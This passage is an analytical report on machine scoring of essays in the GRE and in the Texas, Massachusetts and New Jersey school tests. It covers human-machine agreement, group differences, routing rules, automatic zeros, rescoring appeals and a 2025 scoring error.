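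Human readers can also change their standards together. By 2009, e-rater's scores were higher than human readers' scores, although the two had matched in the original trial. ETS had its current readers rescore 3,000 essays from 2006 and 2007 without seeing the old scores. The new scores were about 0.23 lower on average, so the readers had become stricter. Comparing them with an unchanging engine had revealed the change. The check rule could not have corrected it by itself, because the second readers were presumably just as strict. Averaging in the machine's score would have removed about half of the shift.

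When the engine is used only as a check, a poor engine does little harm. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) biased the engine's model to imitate training on weaker test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, and the agreement of the final writing scores improved, probably because more essays got two human readers. If the machine's score had counted directly, the bias would have affected the results.

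### Group differences

ETS chose the check for the GRE mainly because e-rater and human readers disagreed about certain groups of test takers. For most groups, their average scores were nearly identical. But on issue essays from mainland China, e-rater averaged 3.74 and human readers 3.29. In later data the averages were 3.41 and 2.96, a gap of the same size. On argument essays by African American test takers, e-rater gave lower scores than human readers, averaging about 3.1 compared with 3.3.

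The gap between human and e-rater scores for mainland China does not seem to come from the language, because the two averages for Taiwan were almost the same. A more plausible explanation in Wendler and Bridgeman is that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise long passages of correct but generic text. Human readers learn to mark this down, whereas e-rater rewards its length and structure. The gap was also smaller on argument essays, where memorised passages are harder to use.

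Expert readers who reread the essays with the largest differences concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes undervalued content. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that people seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas the engine adds up weighted features. A reader might decide, for example, that an essay that ignores the task cannot get more than a 3, however good its grammar, but in a weighted sum good grammar can offset almost any other weakness. Ramineni and Williamson don't assume that the human readers were always right, and the research does not settle who judged the African American test takers' essays better.

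Ramineni and Williamson report that the check prevented these differences from harming candidates' scores. That is broadly convincing, but a small part of the engine's bias can still affect results. For example, an essay might deserve a 3 while the engine always gives such essays a 4. If human readers give it a 3 70% of the time, a 2 in 15% of cases and a 4 in the other 15%, its score would average 3.00 with two human readers, about 3.43 under the contributory rule with a one-point limit, and about 3.08 under the check. The check's average is slightly too high because a 4 from a lenient reader matches the engine and stands, while a 2 or a 3 gets a second reading. This bias is less than a fifth as large as under the contributory rule.

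### Empty text and unusual essays

In an early experiment, ETS invited outsiders and some of its own staff to fool e-rater. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and writing assessment specialists, and ETS told them how the engine worked. They wrote 30 essays that they expected to score too high, and 26 did. The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Rambling, illogical essays also worked if they contained relevant words and complex sentences. On a six-point scale, e-rater scored three essays at least three points higher than human readers did.

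ETS then added filters for repetition and off-topic writing. During preparations for the 2008 launch, these caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had given a zero. Under the check rule, the first human reader should catch most of the rest, since a low human score combined with a high machine score triggers a second reading. In a test where the engine's score stands alone, the filters are the main protection. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that, as another protection, trained analysts use software to check all GRE essays for text shared with other essays, and content experts also review the essays.

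Chatbots have made polished but shallow writing much easier to produce. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) summarises an ETS study in which e-rater gave AI-generated GRE essays higher scores than trained human readers did. The essays had excellent grammar and organisation but often weak reasoning. Hao, a research director at ETS, argues that this does not make e-rater flawed, because its developers trained it on human writing, in which good language usually accompanies good thinking. Even so, a candidate who managed to use a chatbot during a test could receive too high a score. Hao considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing and reports that software can detect AI-generated essays with high accuracy, though it will need regular updates as new models appear.

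There is weaker evidence for the opposite worry, that a machine will penalise a brilliant essay that breaks the usual pattern. The participants in the experiment also wrote 24 essays that they expected e-rater to underrate, but it underrated only ten, never by more than two points. This may be because it is harder to deliberately write a good essay that looks bad.

A filter originally kept e-rater from scoring essays of more than 800 words. Most of the essays that ETS flagged as too long had between 800 and 1,000 words. Human readers had given the top score, 6, to 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays in that range. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words. An unusual essay can be very good, which is a reason to send it to a person instead of giving it an automatic low score, as Duolingo does with some odd answers.

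### The publishers' arguments and interests

IELTS, another major English test, is more cautious about machine scoring, which it calls automarking. It accepts that scoring engines are fast, consistent and good at marking short or predictable answers. But it argues that they struggle to assess turn-taking in conversation, implied meaning and the quality of an argument, and that they may misjudge people from groups that were rare in the training data. It therefore considers a hybrid approach "essential" for now, with people marking the answers that the engine scores with low confidence.

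These arguments also suit its business, because the IELTS speaking test has traditionally been an interview with a human examiner, and doubts about machines help sell it. IELTS has also published Ren's (2026) comparison of its test with the new TOEFL. But Cambridge, which owns IELTS jointly with the British Council and the education company IDP, also sells hybrid-marked exams. Cambridge Assessment's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human* lists lower costs and faster results among the benefits of hybrid marking.

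ETS saves money whenever a machine replaces a reader, and its own researchers produced nearly all the evidence on e-rater. It also sells the engine's scores directly, charging US$20 to score two practice essays through its *ScoreItNow! Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE General Test*. Still, ETS published the group differences and the tricks that worked, and it initially chose the more expensive rule for the GRE because of these findings. The older evidence on e-rater does not automatically apply to the 2026 TOEFL, which has new tasks and gives the engine a much larger role.

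Pearson and IELTS draw opposite conclusions about machine scoring of accented speech. Pearson presents machine scoring of pronunciation as a protection, because no human marker can mark candidates down for their accents. Pearson's *AI scoring vs human scoring for language tests* similarly assigns clear-cut aspects of language to AI and more subjective ones to people. IELTS warns that heavily accented speech is harder for a machine to capture and analyse. Both could be right, since software that removes a listener's prejudice may still understand some accents less well than others. Neither backs its argument with scores broken down by accent. Pearson could test its claim by having several trained listeners score the pronunciation of a sample of candidates from each language background and checking whether the machine gives some groups lower scores than the listeners do.

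## Texas school tests and the routing of essays to people

Cambridge sends examiners the answers that its engine scores with low confidence. Texas does the same with its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and has published far more detail about the results. Students take the reading tests every year from grade 3 (about age eight) to grade 8, and again in high school English. A low score can mean remedial classes or a delayed diploma. Scores also count toward the A-to-F grades that the state gives schools and districts. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, took over four school districts between October 2025 and May 2026 because of low scores, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026).

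A 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written answers. The agency introduced a scoring engine that December and cut its human scorers from about 15,000 to just over 5,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. Megan Menchaca, a reporter at the Texas Tribune, quotes an agency spokesperson as saying the system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring" (Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The spokesperson also said that scoring every essay by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

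### How an answer gets its score

Each reading test includes two short written answers, worth one or two points, and an essay worth ten. If people scored the essay, two readers would each give it up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as grammar and spelling, and the agency would add their scores. The engine, made by the testing company Cambium Assessment, predicts those totals.

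The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the engine scores every answer on the English-language tests, and that at least 25% of answers then go to people. (People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.) In spring 2024, the reading tests produced 9,690,388 answers, which the agency's tables divide as follows:

| Route | Reason | Answers | Share |
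|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Chance | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual features | For example, unfamiliar words, or a surprisingly high score for a very short essay | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | The engine's score seems unlikely to match a person's | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| All routed answers | | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |
| No human scorer | | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The human scorers do not see the engine's score. Two people read each routed essay, and if their scores differ by more than a point on ideas or conventions, an expert decides. One person reads each short answer. A second person reads a quarter of them, and an expert settles any disagreement. Answers with unusual features go straight to experts.

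The human score then becomes the score of record, even for answers randomly selected for human scoring, so the random sample affects students' results as well as monitoring the engine. For the other 71.8% of answers, the engine's score is final unless someone later asks for a rescore.

### How the confidence model works

Two models score each answer. For essays, one predicts the first human reader's score and the other predicts the second reader's. Suppose each model gives an essay a 50% chance of a 1 for ideas and a 50% chance of a 2. The possible totals are 2 (25%), 3 (50%) and 4 (25%). The engine assigns the most likely total, 3, even though these probabilities imply a 50% chance that two human readers would give a different total.

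A separate *confidence model* estimates how likely the engine's score is to match the final human one. To build it, Cambium uses human-scored answers that it did not use to train the scoring models. It records a 1 for each answer where engine and human agreed and a 0 where they differed, and then fits a probit regression:

$$P(\text{match}) = \Phi(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)$$

The x terms describe patterns in the two models' outputs, and the b terms are weights fitted to the data. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability. Each essay has one confidence value for ideas and another for conventions. Cambium puts the two on a common scale and adds them. Answers whose confidence is in the lowest tenth for their question go to people. Many of these answers are on the border between two scores.

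Because the cutoff is a percentile, it sets roughly what share of the answers to each question people read, however accurate the engine is on that question. On a one-point question in the first high school English test, people scored 75,321 low-confidence answers. The engine had matched their scores on 95.1% of them, slightly more often than two people matched each other. On a two-point question in grade 4, the engine matched the human score on only 72.4% of a random sample, yet no person read 71% of the answers. More human reading might not have helped much, because two people agreed only 67.9% of the time. But a fixed share for each question is a poor way to allocate readers if the aim is to correct the engine's mistakes.

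### Why Texas retrains the engine

Cambium first trains the engine on answers from earlier trials of the same questions. Students may write differently in the real test, and the people scoring it may apply the rubric a little differently. Cambium therefore retrains the models on human scores from the current random sample and uses the new models to rescore every answer, though any answer with a human score keeps that score.

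The Texas Education Agency calls this "in-window" retraining, but in spring 2024 it happened a few days after testing closed on April 19. The agency wanted human scores to arrive sooner in future. The delay also limited the data, so for the essay in the second high school English test, Cambium had only 2,515 scored answers from a random sample of more than 41,000.

Retraining increases the amount of human scoring because the old and new models each flag about a tenth of the answers for low confidence, and the two sets only partly overlap. Together they flagged 16.4% of all answers instead of 10%. The agency was considering letting only the final model choose these answers, and raising the confidence cutoff or enlarging the random sample to keep the human share at 25%.

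The retraining data for short answers also probably underrepresented difficult answers, because it consisted mainly of answers on which two human scorers had agreed. Cambium built the confidence model from part of this data, so the model may have been trained on too few difficult answers.

An engine that copies each year's scorers will also follow them if they become stricter. ETS discovered such a change on the GRE because its engine had stayed the same. Texas tries to keep its human scorers consistent by using sample answers whose scores a group of educators has agreed on. Scorers must pass a test based on these samples before they start work.

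During scoring, the agency receives daily reports on how closely the engine's scores match those given by people. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the agreement is too low, it pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all affected answers.

### What the spring 2024 results show

The figures for short answers, averaged over 16 questions, show that the confidence model worked:

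| Sample | Exact agreement, two humans | Exact agreement, engine and human | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the random sample, the engine agreed with the human scores slightly better than two people agreed with each other. This comparison favours the engine a little, because the engine is compared with the final human score, after an expert has settled any disagreement. On low-confidence answers, agreement between two people fell by 6 points, while the engine's agreement with the human scores fell by about 15.

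The random sample includes answers that the confidence model would have sent to people anyway. If those are excluded, the engine appears to match human scores on roughly 90% of the short answers it scores alone.

Exact agreement was much lower on essays, partly because the scale is longer. On the random sample, the engine's score for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, matched the human readers' score on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the question. It differed by two points or more on 7% to 13%. Kappa for ideas was still high, between 0.86 and 0.92.

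The engine did not appear harsher than the human readers overall. It gave an average of 4.26 points out of 10 across the eight essay questions, and the human readers gave 4.22. The largest gap on any question was about 0.2 points, with the engine giving the higher score. In grade 3, the engine gave 3.38 points and the human readers gave 3.47.

The agency also compared results for girls and boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families, and English learners. The results were very similar across groups. On two-point questions, for example, exact agreement ranged from 78.1% to 78.8%. One question missed the agency's targets for boys, and one did for English learners. The engine's average essay scores were also close to the human averages in every group, and any gaps were far smaller than the one ETS found for GRE essays from mainland China. These checks cannot detect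 a bias that the engine shares with its human scorers, but they give no reason to think it treats any of these groups worse than people do.

An earlier trial had a similar result. People scored all the written answers in spring 2023, and the agency later ran them through the engine. Region 13 ESC, a regional service centre for schools, reports in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* that the engine met the agency's criteria for all five groups tested.

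### The zeros that nobody reviews

The engine automatically gives some answers a zero before it sends any to people. These include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", repeated text, and answers written mainly in Spanish on the English-language test. An essay also gets an automatic zero if it has eight words or fewer, or if at least 80% of it matches the reading passage, the question or the directions. The agency set these rules, and no person checks the individual zeros.

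In spring 2024, 9.6% of grade 3 essays (about 34,000 children) got a zero for being too short, and 5.4% (about 19,000 children) got a zero for copying. Including smaller categories, nearly 16% of grade 3 essays got an automatic zero, compared with about 10% across all grades.

Most of these zeros are probably right. A person would also give a zero to an answer that is insufficient or has no original writing, and eight words are hardly enough for an essay. The copying rule is riskier, because a child who writes 150 words, 120 of them quoted from the passage, may have made a simple but valid point in the other 30.

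Even the random sample seems to leave out essays that received an automatic zero. A sample of a tenth of all essays would include 10% of those in every grade, but this one included 8.5% in grade 3 and 9.3% in grade 5. Sampling a tenth of only the essays without an automatic zero would give almost exactly those shares. The good agreement figures therefore don't measure whether the automatic zeros are correct. People could check this at little cost by scoring a few hundred of these essays in each grade.

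The agency was also considering whether to stop having people score answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, because nearly all of these answers got zeros. But about 3% of the 1,868 grade 3 essays with this flag earned at least one point for ideas, so automatic zeros would have taken points from about 56 children.

The engine first drew attention when the number of essays with a zero jumped after the first round of machine-scored tests in December 2023. Agency officials pointed out that many of the students were retaking the exam, and that under the rubric even a genuine attempt can get a zero. Districts could make an appointment to view essays with a zero, but they could not ask about the scoring or request a rescore during the appointment, according to the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024).

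### The rescoring dispute

A district or parent can ask for a person to rescore an answer. In 2025, the Dallas school district requested rescores of 5,420 tests, and 35% received a higher score (The Dallas Morning News, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 students gained points, and seven of them went from failing to passing. One of them could then stay in an athletics class with the basketball team, and another had room for an advanced course.

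Districts choose which tests to send for rescoring, so the 35% figure is not a measure of how often the engine gets scores wrong. Districts have good reason to pick students whose essays look better than their scores, or who are just short of a higher level. The agency made this point to the superintendent of Alpine, a small district where about 37% of 79 rescored tests went up.

Human scorers also disagree with each other, and a rescore can raise a result but never lower it. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine and the human readers gave different scores for ideas to about 46% of the essays. Their average scores were nearly the same, so the human score must have been higher in roughly half of those cases. If a district had picked essays at random for rescoring, about 23% would have gained points for ideas, even though the engine was not too harsh overall.

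The later figures fit this explanation. Statewide requests rose from 21,620 in spring 2025 to 64,489 in spring 2026. By late July 2025, 28% of that year's requests had led to a higher score. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, which would be about 21% of requests if all the increases came from them. Districts may have sent the most promising cases first and then added weaker ones, which would lower the success rate. Better scoring could also have lowered it.

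(The figures for 2024 are harder to compare. Menchaca gives 2,758 requests for the whole state, while The Dallas Morning News reports that Dallas alone asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers and that about 43% gained points. One may be counting tests and the other individual answers.)

Of the scores that the state corrected on appeal in 2026, people had originally given 42% and the engine 58%. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so human scores were overrepresented among the corrections. This doesn't prove that the engine is more accurate, because people get the answers that are hardest to score.

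The agency's preferred statistic is no better as an error rate. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a Tribune article republished by San Angelo LIVE!, reports that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all written reading answers in 2026. Using that percentage as an error rate assumes that every answer nobody rescored was scored correctly the first time.

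The districts' best evidence comes from grade 3. Dallas submitted about 450 third graders' tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the rescored grade 3 tests. Ordinary disagreement between scorers should rarely produce a four-point change. Dallas may have picked the worst cases from thousands of essays, which could explain part of the result, but the original scores in those cases were probably badly wrong. One possible cause is the automatic zeros, which were most common in grade 3 the year before, but the reported figures do not show how many of the rescored essays had first received a zero.

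A group of districts sued over the engine in 2024 and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is correct for a single essay but less convincing as a reason to dismiss all evidence from rescoring, because a large and consistent difference on a fair sample would show that the engine was harsher than people. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on its tests and testified for it, blamed the lower results on a real decline in achievement.

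A better comparison would start with random samples of engine-scored answers, human-scored answers and automatic zeros from each grade. New readers would score them without knowing the original score or its source, and the agency would count decreases as well as increases. If the new scores were usually higher than the engine's but not higher than the original human scores, the engine would be too harsh. If both kinds of score rose about as often as they fell, the problem would be that essay scores are unreliable in general. Adding some of the tests that districts chose would also show how much their selection matters. The readers would not know which answers were appeals, because a reader who knows that a score can only go up may be more generous.

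The agency already has much of this evidence, because every year readers who can't see the computer's score also score a random tenth of most answers. Publishing the 2025 results for grade 3 would explain much of what happened in Dallas. The automatic zeros would still need a separate check.

### Who can afford to appeal

A rescore costs $50 per test if the score does not improve and nothing if it does. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* says a request must include a purchase order number and the agency bills the district. If Dallas paid for each of the roughly 3,500 rescored tests whose scores did not improve in 2025, it spent about $176,000, or more than $90 for every score that rose.

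A large district can take that risk, but the principal of the Dallas high school, where most families have low incomes, thought parents were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore. The Texas teachers' association ATPE complains that districts must either accept doubtful scores or put up the money for rescoring (ATPE's *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*).

When the district pays, it also has a reason to choose the students whose extra points would help its own rating. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's reporting, says that more than 250 districts and charter school networks asked for rescores that year. Dallas estimated that requested and automatic rescores together had raised the ratings of five of its schools. Another district, North East, requested none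 because it did not expect rescores to help its students' scores or its schools' ratings. A student whose essay score is too low may have nobody to appeal for them if they are far from the next level.

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has had people rescore a student's essay for free, without an appeal, when the student's total is one point short of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, does not require this rescoring until the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Districts can still pay for other rescores, and one told the Tribune that it submitted essays from students who were two points short.

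The automatic rule is much fairer than the old system because a student's chances no longer depend on a district's budget or a parent's confidence. However, it can only help students who just missed a level because of a low essay score, and doesn't change the results of those who just reached one because of a high score. That may be sensible when failing has serious consequences, but it will raise the pass rate slightly even if the original scores were right on average.

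Rescoring the essays of students just below a cutoff could also produce better evidence than the appeals do, since nobody reads the essays before choosing them. The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* explains that districts receive each student's original and new scores. A statewide summary, with separate figures for essays first scored by people and by the engine, would allow a fairer comparison. The essays would still not be a random sample, because students just below a cutoff are somewhat more likely than others to have had bad luck with their scores.

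### The corrections of September 2026

In September 2026, the agency raised the scores of about 27,200 students, roughly twice as many as had gained from the rescores that spring. The corrections concerned "text entry" questions, in which students type a number, a word or a short phrase, and not the essays in dispute. The agency says its scoring engine had not scored any of the text entry questions. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that content experts found the missing credit during an annual review. The changes affected about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency carried out the review itself, so no district had to suspect a mistake or risk $50 to have it corrected.

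## Massachusetts and New Jersey: what a human sample catches

Massachusetts has people read a smaller share of its school essays than Texas does. In 2025, about 1,400 Massachusetts essays got wrong scores, and the state found out because a teacher noticed. New Jersey once had a person read every essay but now leaves most of them to software. Both states rely on people reading a small share of essays to catch the software's mistakes.

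### Two arrangements in one programme

The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) tests students in English and mathematics in grades 3 through 8 and grade 10. Each essay earns up to four or five points for ideas, depending on the grade, and up to three for grammar and other conventions. The state began considering automated scoring in 2018, hoping to report results sooner, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019).

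In grades 3 to 8, the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) now uses an engine to give each essay its first score, and people provide a "read-behind score" on 10% of the essays. In grade 10, the engine and a person each score every essay. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* does not explain how the state combines the two scores or what happens when they differ. People still score all the shorter written answers.

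Grade 10 used to have much higher stakes than the other grades because students had to pass its tests to graduate. Voters ended that requirement in November 2024 by approving the ballot measure Question 2. In 2025, students took the tests for the first time since the change, according to WBZ NewsRadio's *Lowell Schools Pass Pre-Pandemic MCAS Scores Amid Struggles Statewide*. The share of tenth graders who met expectations in English fell by six percentage points that year. The state's slides, *2025 MCAS and Accountability Results* (2025), mention "some evidence of impact from Question 2".

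The results still matter for schools in every grade. In 2025 the state classified 280 of 1,590 schools as needing assistance or intervention, according to New England Public Media (2025). But a wrong essay score can now do much less harm to a tenth grader, who still gets a human reading that most younger students don't. The stakes for students may rise again. Pedro Martinez, the state's education commissioner, discussed new graduation requirements in an interview with Herz (2026), *How the state's new education commissioner is addressing the biggest problems*. In September 2026, Massachusetts DESE (2026) asked schools for feedback on end-of-course exams.

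### The 2025 error

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' essays did not match their preliminary scores, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, thought one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

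The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE put the total at about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The Boston.com article *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* also gives DESE's figure of one or two affected students per district on average. But 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Perhaps most districts had one or two affected students and a few had many.

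DESE blamed a "technical issue" that it said was resolved in early August, but it did not explain in its statement what had failed. Two newsletters give contradictory details. ClassCloud writes that the engine took points from students who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks, but AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update* writes that the students did use quotation marks. Neither account explains how an essay worth 6 could get a 0.

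The best account of the scoring system comes from Rhode Island, which licenses the same tests for grades 3 to 8. Cognia runs both states' programmes and pools the answers for scoring. The *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), by Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education, describes new testing, scoring and reporting platforms that year, and a move to a new scoring company, Measurement Incorporated. Cognia sent the company the essays and received the scores electronically.

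A fault in this exchange is one possible cause. The company's system sends essays that look copied, off-topic or not written in English to expert scorers. But if an essay reaches the engine without its text, the system automatically labels it "blank", and no person checks it. A good essay that lost its text on the way could therefore get no points. This would not explain errors of one or two points, though some of those may have been ordinary disagreement between scorers. Neither DESE nor Cognia has confirmed that any text went missing.

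### What a random tenth would catch

If people had read a random 10% of the essays, as the term "read-behind" suggests, they would have read 75,000. That sample would have included about 140 of the 1,400 essays with wrong scores, or only 0.19% of the essays read.

Whether anyone noticed them would depend on which statistics the programme calculated. Suppose that the engine and the human readers normally gave the same score to 65% of essays, with a kappa of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 1.6 points in the scores. Suppose also that all 140 errors were as bad as the one in Lowell, with the engine giving six points too few:

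| Result for the 75,000 essays | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Engine's average score | Same as the human average | 0.01 points lower |
| Six-point gaps | Almost none | About 140 |

The fall in exact agreement is smaller than the normal random variation for a sample of this size, which is about 0.17 percentage points. Even kappa would barely change. A manager who looked only at the averages would conclude that the engine was working well.

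An alarm for large individual disagreements would work much better. The programme could, for example, investigate whenever the engine and a person differ by at least four points. If people read a random share *s* of the essays and *m* essays in the state have errors this large, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

$$P = 1-(1-s)^m$$

With a 10% sample, this gives:

| Essays with very large errors | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Expected number outside the sample |
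|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 65% | 9 |
| 50 | 99% | 45 |
| 1,400 | Almost 100% | 1,260 |

A random sample can therefore be very good at revealing a widespread fault and still miss nine out of ten affected students. If staff corrected only the essays in the sample, the other 1,260 scores would stay wrong. Staff could correct those too by finding the cause and searching for every essay it could have affected.

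Some alarms would be false, because human and machine scores occasionally differ widely on a strange essay. If this happened once in 2,000 essays, the sample would produce about 38 false alarms, and an expert could reread all of those essays. In grade 10, where every essay has both a human and a machine score, the same alarm could cover every student.

The calculation depends on how the programme draws its sample. If it picks individual essays at random, it should find about a tenth of the errors, even if they all come from a few schools or a single afternoon. If it picks whole batches, it could miss a cluster completely. Either method could miss a fault that occurs after the comparison, for example while someone transfers scores to student records. The 750,000 essays may include some from grade 10, which would make the sample of younger students' essays smaller. Cognia found 1,400 errors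 but may have missed others. It also had the score distributions of randomly selected batches rechecked, but a few wrong scores would barely change a distribution.

### Which tenth people read

According to the technical report, the essays sent to expert scorers in grades 3 to 8 are the 10% on which the engine is least confident, not a random sample. The experts' scores replace the engine's on those essays, and the engine's score is the score of record for the other 90%. Texas also routes essays to human scorers, but it sends them a random sample as well.

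DESE told Boston.com that people score 10% of the essays so that the state can compare the scores and look for discrepancies. But according to the technical report, the design "yields no paired human–machine scores", so Cognia could not calculate agreement for the 2025 essays. The report covers Rhode Island, but it says Massachusetts used the same procedures except where noted, and it notes no difference here. Either Massachusetts had an additional sample that the report leaves out, or the state's description of its human check is wrong.

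If the technical report is right, people may have read none of the 1,400 essays before the scores went to schools. If the engine had given these scores low confidence ratings, an expert would have scored the essays and replaced the wrong scores. Presumably the ratings were high, or the fault occurred after the routing. Crocker-Roberge suggested that the "90-10 ratio" of machine to human scoring might not yet be accurate enough for high-stakes results. But doubling the human share would not have helped much if the extra essays were the tenth with the next-lowest confidence. Having people check a small random sample of the high-confidence scores would have been more useful.

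Most of the published evidence on the engine's accuracy comes from trials before the test. Measurement Incorporated aimed to collect 2,000 human-scored essays for each question and set aside about 15% of them to check the engine. Kappa between engine and human scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, usually close to the kappa between two human scorers. The weakest result was for ideas on a grade 8 question, where kappa was 0.89 between two humans but 0.80 between engine and human. That drop of 0.09 was just within the company's limit of 0.10.

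These results are good, but no one could have predicted the 2025 error from them. A set of 300 essays will often contain no example of a fault that affects about one essay in 540. A trial also cannot reveal a fault that first appears when the live system is running.

The company checks its human scorers more closely. It secretly mixes essays with known scores into their work, equal to 5% of the number they score, and cancels a scorer's marks if the results are unsatisfactory. The report describes no similar test of the engine during live scoring. Cognia could send essays with known scores through the whole system every day, from the testing platform to the final record. If an essay worth 6 came back with a 0, staff would know something was wrong before any school saw the results.

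The 2025 error also differs from the problem that critics had predicted. When Massachusetts was considering automated essay scoring, Les Perelman, a prominent opponent, objected that machines "do not understand meaning; they just count". *Statement from Les Perelman, Ph.D., to MA BESE on "Automated Test Scoring"* lists essay length and rare words among the features that engines use as substitutes for quality. Measurement Incorporated's engine does calculate about 850 features of this general kind, but relying on them would normally produce moderate errors across many essays and would rarely turn a 6 into a 0.

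### The teacher's check

The Lowell teacher could see both the essay and its score, and presumably knew how well the student usually wrote. Schools' preliminary reports include students' answers to essay questions the state has released, with their scores. A teacher who sees a 0 for a strong writer has a reason to read the essay.

This is still an unreliable safeguard. The scores arrive in summer, when many teachers are away, and a teacher is more likely to report a score that is too low than one that is too high. Only the Lowell report is publicly known, although there were about 1,400 wrong scores. Even if each wrong score had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of prompting a report, the chance of at least one report would be 75%. So the discovery in Lowell is no evidence that teachers would usually catch a particular student's wrong score, or a fault that affected only 20 essays.

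It helped so many students because Cognia looked for other cases, so even students whose teachers had noticed nothing got new scores. In Texas, by contrast, a rescore request covers only the tests that the district submits.

The state does not appear to have changed the 10% arrangement in response. DESE's description, last updated on September 26, 2025, still gives the same share, and the technical report's account of essay scoring does not mention the error. Schools also have little time to find mistakes. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave them four working days, from August 6 to 11, to report discrepancies. For 2026, Massachusetts DESE (2026) warned that student reports and official school results would not reflect discrepancies reported after the window closed. According to Cognia's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), the first version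 of that year's early results left out essays, so teachers could not use it to check essay scores.

### New Jersey's move to machine scoring

New Jersey started with a rule much like the one ETS used for the GRE. From around 2016, one person and one engine scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. An essay scored 6 by the person and 0 by the engine would have gone to another reader. Jeffrey Hauger, who ran the state's testing until 2018, recalled that "the human was always involved throughout the process back then".

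The state then gradually stopped having a person read every essay. By 2025, an automated system was the only scorer for about 90% of the essays on the state's main tests and high school exit exams, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

In spring 2026 the state introduced new tests from Cambium, the company behind the Texas engine, under a two-year, $58.7 million contract. In these adaptive tests, software chooses later questions based on a student's earlier answers, but the writing part is a single task. Cambium planned to train its engine on human-scored answers from the previous autumn's practice tests. The system sends "unusual" or "borderline" answers to human scorers supplied by Measurement Incorporated.

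Cambium's proposal assumed that people would score 25% of the answers. If that happened, the new tests had more human scoring than the old ones, even though much of the public criticism came with the new tests. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment said he was comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of student writing. By that standard, the 2025 arrangement relied too heavily on the engine, but the 2026 plan did not. As in Massachusetts, though, the percentage matters less than whether people read any of the answers that the engine scores with high confidence.

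### The state's defence and the objections

Michael Yaple, a spokesperson for New Jersey's education department, said that regular quality checks make sure the engine's scores match human ones. He also pointed out that Cambium does not use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, which can invent information. The distinction is fair, but the Massachusetts engine was not generative either, so avoiding generative AI would not prevent a fault like the one there. New Jersey declined to comment on problems in other states.

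Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants trained educators to score the tests and a person to check the writing of any student who fails. Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, an advocacy group, worries that students with unusual writing styles will lose points, and says many parents don't know that software scores their children's work. Both groups oppose high-stakes testing in general, so better scoring would not fully satisfy them.

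*New Jersey's Move to Adaptive Testing*, from the local site NJ21st, raises a narrower objection. It reported in March 2026 that the site's public records requests had produced no technical material showing how the state checked the adaptive tests' accuracy. The first live tests had only just begun, so the state could not yet have had full results from them, but it should have been able to show how the engine performed on the autumn practice answers.

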